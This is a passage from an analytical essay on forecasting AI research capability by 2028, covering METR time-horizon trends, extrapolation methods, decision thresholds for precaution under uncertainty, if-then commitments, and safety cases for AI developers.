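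The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to become twice as long. If the horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ in D days, the doubling time is D / log₂(h₂/h₁). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released a little under a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A twelvefold rise is 3.6 doublings, so each took about 97 days. METR estimates the doubling time from more models by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons.

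Some of the measurements behind that line are weak. When METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but humans had been timed on only five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the slope, but an error that grew with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

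The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may have made progress that year look faster than it was. But this can't fully explain the pace, because the rise from one hour to 12 took place above that range and was nearly as fast.

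### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of that length is 3.8 doublings away, since 167/12 is about 13.9 and log₂ 13.9 is 3.8. Three working months, a more natural reading of "months-long", is 5.4 doublings away. The dates depend on which of METR's doubling times the forecaster uses:

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of three months |
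|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | December 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | May 2027 |

The same organisation's data therefore put the one-month horizon either 11 months or two years after the starting point. On the slowest trend, the three-month horizon arrives days before A's deadline, so a small delay would make A false.

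The data are not enough to determine which row is right. A long window includes more models, but using it means assuming that the same process has operated since 2019. A short window can pick up a real change, but it includes fewer models, so a lucky run may look like a new trend. People who prefer the short window usually point out that companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for reaching correct answers. That is a reason to believe that something changed, but it doesn't show whether the faster pace will last.

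The choice of time window also affects who has to justify their prediction. A sceptic who expects the doubling time to go back from 89 days to 196 is predicting that the trend since 2024 will break and the trend since 2019 will resume. The forecaster can't put the burden of proof on her simply by choosing where the graph begins.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast made when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after the model that had set the five-hour mark.

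In November 2026, METR updated its measurements using a set of tasks that included longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

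This allows a rough check on the table. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Extrapolating from 12 hours in February gives a horizon by then of 25 hours on the trend since 2019, 36 on the trend since 2023 and 62 on the trend since 2024. A 40-hour week is closest to the middle estimate. METR had changed its tasks, though, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Starting again from 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon reaches one month in April 2027 and three months in October 2027. With a doubling time of 196 days, it still reaches three months in August 2028. The choice of window therefore matters less than it did in February, unless "months-long" means projects longer than three months. A six-month horizon would arrive in March 2029 on the slower trend, too late for A.

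### How long to expect a trend to last

All these dates assume the horizon keeps doubling. The usual objection is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then flattens. An epidemic slows when few people are left to infect. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody found it worthwhile to develop anything faster.

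Scott Alexander answers this objection in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay. He agrees that growth must flatten sometime but says we can't infer from this when it will. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they went on falling. Energy forecasters made much the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would slow, but the next model was well above their forecast.

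Alexander thinks that the best way to predict a break is to understand what produces the trend. Anyone who claims to understand it should show their calculations of things like data-centre growth. Anyone who doesn't should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is a years old, a simple version of the rule gives it this chance of lasting at least x more years:

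a / (a + x)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old and had a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years, or a 22% chance of breaking. That is a reasonable figure for A's deadline too. But the result again depends heavily on the starting date. If we count only the faster trend since 2024, it is about three years old and has a 40% chance of breaking within two years.

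Lindy's law also assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its life. But people may be paying attention to AI now because the trend has reached levels that are expensive to maintain, in which case it could be closer to its end than its age suggests. Alexander's examples are cases he collected in which people wrongly predicted a flattening, so they show that the mistake is common, but not how often such predictions are right.

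A commenter on another post on his blog, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, defends trend forecasts by citing their record on Moore's law, American economic output and solar power. The commenter suggests giving equal chances to progress that is slower than the trend, on trend, or faster, which makes AGI about 66% likely within the period the trend implies. That figure is too high if the deadline is the exact date on the trend line, because half of the on-trend cases would come slightly late, making the chance nearer 50%.

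### Infinite population in November 2026

Population growth provides a much older trend that broke. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a formula to estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. With t as the year, the number of people was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the formula, the population nearly doubles each time the number of years left until 13 November 2026 (2026.87) halves, and it becomes infinite on that date. The formula gives about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s, within a decade of publication, and then fell as people had fewer children.

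Lindy's law would have done badly on world population growth. It gives a two-thousand-year-old trend a 99.5% chance of lasting another ten years. Yet anyone could see in 1960 that the population formula had to fail before November 2026, because it gave an infinite population by then, which the Earth can't hold. A critic could prove that the trend would break without knowing that falling birth rates would cause it. So the demand to explain why a trend will break is too strict if it requires naming the mechanism. Showing that the trend leads to something impossible by a certain date is enough to show that it will break by then.

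An ordinary exponential never becomes infinite, so the critic can't point to such a date. A three-month horizon is possible, since people do projects of that length. To predict that AI systems won't reach it by 2028, the critic needs to identify a limit that would take effect before then.

The most obvious reason a trend might break is that its inputs can't keep growing as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, attributes part of the trend's recent speed to the growing share of computing that companies spend on reinforcement learning. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50%, with its total computing unchanged, has 50 times as much for reinforcement learning, but after that the share can at most double. The post forecast that growth in the horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold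 a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

METR looked for such limits when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR warned that its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that it has no confidence in the conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 12 months also cover only about half the time left before A's deadline.

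### The shape of the curve in the AI 2027 model

Some forecasters expect the opposite kind of break, in which progress speeds up. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers. One part of the model extrapolated METR's horizons. It gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T days, then n doublings take

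T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, as population does in 2026 in von Foerster's model.

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in physics, published a long criticism of the model. Among other things, titotal objected that the authors had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted the past data poorly, and that it largely determined the answer. The starting horizon hardly affects the forecast with such a curve.

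Choosing the accelerating curve mostly decides the forecast date, whatever AI systems can do now. Starting from the present figures of a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and a first doubling time of 131 days, the curve reaches a three-month horizon in August 2027. If the best system in February 2026 could manage only one-second tasks, the curve would still reach three months by April 2029, about 20 months later. With a constant doubling time, starting from one second instead of 12 hours would delay the date by about five and a half years.

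Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the model, replied for its authors. He accepted some specific criticisms but defended acceleration, mainly on conceptual grounds. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. And a system able to do everything that people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be unlimited. If such systems will ever exist, the curve has to bend upwards at some point.

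This last argument, that the curve must eventually steepen because general intelligence has no maximum task length, resembles the slogan about sigmoids, that the curve must eventually flatten because nothing grows for ever. Neither argument gives a date. On the past data, titotal had the better case, because METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve. The faster doublings since 2024 could be the start of an acceleration or a one-off change of pace.

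Early results didn't settle this either. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the scenario's accelerating line required a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year, though GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. A model reached four hours in early 2026, a few months late.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that small changes in assumed acceleration can produce large differences in forecast dates. Forecasters who had all seen METR's work at Anthropic disagreed in this way. In November 2026, Kokotajlo said it seemed the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

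### From test tasks to research

To predict from the trend in METR's time horizons that AI systems will be able to do open-ended research, a forecaster needs the *bridging premise* that a system which completes test tasks of a given length can also do open-ended research of that length. That premise could be false even if the trend continues.

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would match the computing power of a human brain by 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, an imagined Moravec says he has considered the reasons Moore's law might break and found them unconvincing. He had met the burden of proof placed on him, and computers did reach his estimate in time. But nobody had human-level AI in 2010, because computing power alone wasn't enough.

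There are good reasons to believe at least a weaker form of the premise. METR's long tasks can't be split into short ones, so an agent has to keep track of what it has tried and recover from its mistakes, as researchers do. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ widely. AI companies have also seen gains in their own work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%.

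The agents thus succeed more often on the longer tasks now than they did in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks are comparable, the agents' time horizon more than doubled in about seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the comparison is uncertain.

The same figures show how much test results can differ from performance in ordinary research. A success rate of 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours, while the horizon on METR's tasks is a working week. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, so a task that takes METR's contractors a week might take an OpenAI researcher much less time.

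The other likely cause is how METR chooses its tasks. Most are well specified and have answers a program can check, which is seldom true of real research. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Reinforcement learning also works best where answers can be checked quickly, so training may improve the skills these tasks test more than other skills.

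The November update included some work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI staff said the key ideas behind the company's recent models still came mostly from people, though some researchers had developed ideas with an agent.

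The writer Ramez Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. Using a success rate of 80%, he estimates that AI systems can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

If the gap stays constant, a factor of 33 only delays the forecast by about five doublings, which take 15 months at 89 days each or 2.7 years at 196. That delay would still push A past 2028 on most rows of the table. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the forecaster needs a separate doubling time for real research instead of a fixed delay, and there are only a few months of data to estimate it from.

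METR's visit to Anthropic provides a different kind of evidence, about the speed of progress itself. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index of test results (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people were still in charge of the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

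This result also depends on the choice of window, since METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

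Even if METR is right, the finding is weak evidence for or against A. The doubter in the online exchange had already accepted that partial automation might make research 1.5 or 2 times as fast while people kept doing the most important parts. Both sides expected such a result, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

It bears more on B (much faster AI progress), because it suggests that research can speed up considerably before AI systems do any of it alone. In the earlier example, the minister gave A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.6 if A happens. If she now raises her probability of B without A from 0.1 to 0.3, her overall probability of B rises from 0.35 to 0.45, while her probability of A stays the same.

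## The view that the stakes set the bar

The minister may have to act before the referee and the forecaster agree on how long a trend will last. She can argue that the harm a mistake would do determines how much evidence she needs that AI will carry out months-long research unaided by the end of 2028. If much faster AI progress could seriously harm a country that hasn't prepared for it, some preparations make sense while such research is still improbable.

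### Two ways to be wrong

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) gives the classic argument that the consequences of such mistakes should help set the standard of proof. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

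The philosopher Heather Douglas developed the argument. In a passage quoted in Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), she compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, to avoid sending home anyone who has. A criminal court tries hard to avoid convicting the innocent, and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

A short calculation shows how the two costs set the standard. Suppose that acting on a false claim costs F, that failing to act on a true one costs M, and that the claim has probability p. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which means when

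p > F / (F + M)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If sending a heart-attack patient home is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the hospital should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1/51, or about 2%.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating monkeys but too low for inoculating children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, but the harm from being wrong depends on how the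 vaccine is used.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. That is true, but it matters less than he suggests. A forecaster who isn't sure whether to give A 10% or 20% can report the whole range, and the minister can check whether her decision would be the same at both ends.

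Douglas gives a better answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she points out that researchers make risky choices long before they report a result. When they test whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, they have to decide how large a difference between treated and untreated animals counts as significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error. Officials who read the conclusion may never learn that someone made this choice. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides what score on a test of dangerous capabilities should count as a warning.

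Others think that letting social values into such choices makes science worse. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that it encourages wishful thinking and would make it harder for scientists to agree, because people's values differ. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that significance tests, the usual example in this debate, are a poor model of how risk assessors should work.

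For A, Jeffrey's division of labour seems the best starting point, because the forecaster can state a probability and the minister can decide what to do about it. Douglas's examples are a good reason for the forecaster to publish her cut-offs too, so the minister can see which kind of error they favour.

### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, applies the same idea to public debate about AI. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present risks.

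His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned their managers of a possible catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected angrily.

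NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years. It eventually lost two in 135 flights.

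Price concludes that the burden of proof in the AI debate is uneven. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs an exceptionally strong case. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, similarly wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and says most of the reassuring arguments he hears fall far short of it.

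Price also asks whether people who dismiss the risk have allowed for the possibility that they are mistaken. That possibility can easily account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, which is five thousand times her original figure.

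*Challenger* is a favourable example for Price because waiting for warmer weather would have required little sacrifice and would probably have worked. Stopping AI research for several years would require a substantial sacrifice and might not work. "Big bang, low bar" accounts only for the size of the bang, but the bar also depends on what we give up by taking the precaution and how much good it does.

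### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Without it, there is a probability p of a loss L. The precaution averts a share r of that loss. Its expected benefit is p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold:

p > C / (rL)

If a precaution costs 1 and would avert a fifth of a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. The earlier formula gives the same answer, because a false alarm costs 1 and a missed danger costs 199 (the 200 the precaution would have saved, minus its cost).

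The threshold moves a long way when the cost or the effectiveness changes, even though the possible loss in every row below is 1,000:

| Precaution | Cost (C) | Share averted (r) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and fairly effective | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Expensive and fairly effective | 100 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Expensive and very effective | 100 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Cheap and nearly useless | 1 | 0.002 | 50% |

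It is therefore consistent for the minister to fund monitoring of AI research but refuse to ban it. A ban would also face the objection that a state needs more than a contested probability to justify restricting people's freedom.

In this formula, p is the probability of the loss, not the probability of A. Suppose the loss would follow whenever B happened. The referee gives A only a 1% chance, but he agreed that B has a 60% chance if A is true. B therefore has at least a 0.6% chance, which is just above the threshold for the cheap precaution. He can vote for the minister's plan while still saying that A is almost certainly false.

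None of this makes A more likely. If the forecaster raises her estimate because B would be grave, and the minister then applies a threshold that already accounts for that gravity, they count the stakes twice. For example, if the true chance of the loss is 0.2%, the cheap precaution saves 0.4 on average, which is less than its cost of 1. If the forecaster rounds the chance up to 1% to be safe, the precaution appears to save 2.

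Jeffrey makes a related point about faith, using the example of Socrates, who urged people to inquire even if they might never learn anything. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of seeking it, the search is rational even when its chance of success is as low as 1 in 1,000. Jeffrey says faith in such cases means committing to a line of action and doesn't require believing that the search will succeed.

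### Pascal's mugging

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so someone could justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. If your wallet is worth 1 and handing it over would avert a fifth of the harm, handing it over is justified once the threatened loss exceeds 5 billion. If you become more doubtful, he can threaten a larger loss.

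Bengio and Price both reply that the probabilities in the AI debate aren't tiny. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction at 5%. He adds that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite, because many finite losses would be unacceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported estimates from 272 experts, who put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

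According to that study, biases may have inflated the figures, which agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. An error of that size could turn 5% into 0.5%, which is the threshold for the cheap precaution and far below the thresholds for the expensive ones. Still, people who plan for floods or fires normally work with figures like 0.5%.

The reply doesn't work against someone who thinks the probability is tiny. One participant in an online debate about AI risk guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years was 1 in 10 million. On that estimate, a precaution that averts a fifth of the risk is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 50 million times the cost of the precaution. An advocate could claim that extinction is that bad, but her case would then depend almost entirely on the size of L, as the mugger's does. She would do better to argue about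 the evidence for the estimate.

### What precaution can cost

Delaying AI could also delay medical discoveries and economic growth, and these losses belong in C. Bengio accepts that the benefits could be extraordinary, but argues that doubling life expectancy quickly isn't worth a serious risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, and that it might be better to cure cancer a little later. That is reasonable, but the comparison needs numbers. If a delay means losing benefits worth 50 in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 0.5% to above 25%.

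Governments may also carry out a precaution badly. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks that society usually regulates technology too heavily, so campaigning for more AI regulation will probably push it further past the best level. He calls this a personal bias and doesn't prove it. But if real policies typically cost three times as much as their supporters expect, the threshold for the cheap precaution should be 1.5%.

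Both sides can also claim to be cautious. Many people in the West want to develop AI faster because they fear China will otherwise get powerful weapons first, and Bengio calls this a tragic dilemma. He worries that governments will prioritize the danger from a rival because it is familiar, and neglect the danger of losing control of AI because it seems speculative.

A precaution against one danger can increase another. Suppose the original loss has a 1% chance, so the cheap precaution saves 2 on average and costs 1. If it also raises the chance of a different loss of 500 by 0.2 percentage points, it adds an average loss of 1, which cancels the gain. Calling the policy precautionary doesn't show whether it is worthwhile, so the minister has to estimate how it affects both risks.

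The minister might hope to avoid these estimates by choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule, called *minimax*, for cases where nobody can justify a prior. But it helps little if acting and not acting could both end in catastrophe. Jeffrey also notes that Wald proved that, under weak conditions, someone who follows the rule chooses as if they had started from the least favourable prior. So if the minister uses minimax to avoid assigning a probability to A, she may end up acting as if A were very likely.

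### A minimal argument for acting now

The philosopher Richard Chappell has tried to find the weakest premises that would justify taking AI risk seriously. He is concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would go far beyond A. Shortened, his argument is:

1. People will develop ASI eventually, since nothing in principle prevents it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, so it has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five.
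3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of humanity losing control of its future.
5. Therefore, AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Alex Flint made a similar case in 2021. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reduces it to four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, companies are deploying AI for profit without coordinating, and prudence requires precaution. Chappell's version requires weaker assumptions, because a reader who is 99% sure that ASI won't arrive within five years can still accept it.

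An AI researcher replied to Chappell that the chance of ASI in any given decade is far below 1%, and that present progress is no evidence of ASI because language models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them. The researcher argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. As a historical warning, the researcher cited Ada Lovelace, who cautioned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's planned computer. Another century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

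Chappell answered that decades with surprising progress and worried experts are more likely than others to produce ASI. He also said that Lovelace could reasonably have given rapid progress a 1% chance while expecting an obstacle. He is right that a long delay doesn't refute a 1% estimate. But another critic objected that hardly anything could refute such an estimate. If the decade passes without ASI, someone who gave it a 2% chance can still claim to have been right. This objection is correct for a single forecast, so the 1% has to rest on reasons that people can examine now.

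The same critic compared citing worried experts to citing religious believers, arguing that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in AI arriving soon, and that the stakes in Hinduism are also enormous. A defender of Chappell replied that Hinduism conflicts with ordinary scientific views of the world, whereas AI doesn't, and that serious companies are spending heavily to build AI. The defender also made a rough estimate, starting from an assumed 25% chance that human-level AI arrives within a century. Spreading that evenly gives 2.5% per decade, and cutting it to a fifth for the coming decade leaves 0.5%, which the defender still thought was worth worrying about.

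The AI researcher's other objections would still apply even if the 1% were right. The researcher argues that governments, companies and universities already work on AI risk, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Both are claims about r in the formula, the share of the loss that one more precaution would avert. If r is close to zero, even a likely disaster doesn't justify the spending. This is the strongest reply to Chappell, because none of his premises is about whether any precaution would work. It is less convincing against measures that a company can test today, such as protecting AI systems from theft.

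### Fixing the response in advance

People who disagree about p can sometimes agree on what to do if a capability appears. Karnofsky explains how in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company or regulator promises to require certain safeguards if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay development or release if those safeguards aren't ready.

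His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person he imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, the developer must ensure that even a determined user can't get such advice from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until it has done both, the developer may not release the model or even keep it.

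The commitment doesn't require anyone to prove that the capability will appear. Someone who expects it soon also expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than tests. Suppose the tests cost 0.05, and the precaution from the earlier example costs 1 but is needed only if the tripwire capability appears. The precaution would then save 200, for a net gain of 199. The commitment is worthwhile when p is above 0.05/199, or about 0.025%. That is a twentieth of the threshold for buying the precaution now, provided the tests detect the capability and the safeguards are ready in time.

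The referee, the forecaster and the minister could all sign such a commitment about A, though the referee would expect it never to apply. They might agree that if a company's AI systems complete a three-month research project unaided, the company must tell the government and let in outside inspectors.

Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Companies that keep their commitments may also fall behind companies that made none, so he suggests an escape clause that releases a company if a competitor outside the arrangement is close to building something more capable. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thinks that regulation, and probably international agreement, will eventually have to replace them.

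Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company achieves less if others carry on. But an if-then commitment is useful because it settles the company's response before the capability arrives, and outsiders can't rely on that response if the company can change it on its own.

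### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests and expert advice, it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

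Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evidence had settled the matter. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level.

In August, OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out the capability. Had it required proof of the capability first, it could have continued as before until September. If the later tests had shown that Astra lacked the capability, the precautions would have meant some weeks of slower work. A government agency could adopt the same rule for A by treating a system as capable of unaided research once its developer can no longer rule that out.

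The case also shows how much a company can decide for itself. OpenAI defined Critical, ran the tests and chose the response. In 2024, when the framework was still labelled "Beta", Karnofsky described its Critical level as halting further development of a model unless safeguards lowered the model's risk score. In 2026, the designation led to stronger safeguards and, as Fortune (2026) reported, a limited release. OpenAI may have judged the safeguards sufficient, but outsiders had little way to check.

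### Making developers show that a system is safe

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must make one. If the regulator still has doubts after reading it, the operator isn't allowed to go ahead, so the operator bears the burden of persuasion. Requiring safety cases for AI would reverse the referee's rule, under which the forecaster must prove that a capability is coming. The developer would instead have to show that the capability is absent or that safeguards will contain it.

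*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for this reversal on the grounds that developers have the information. It cites Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who dissented in 1995 when New Zealand tried to continue its case against French nuclear tests. He reasoned that a party whose actions threaten irreversible damage should bear the burden of proof because it may hold most of the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies this reasoning to AI developers and concludes that governments should not let them sell a product until its possible harms, including any threat to human existence, are fully understood.

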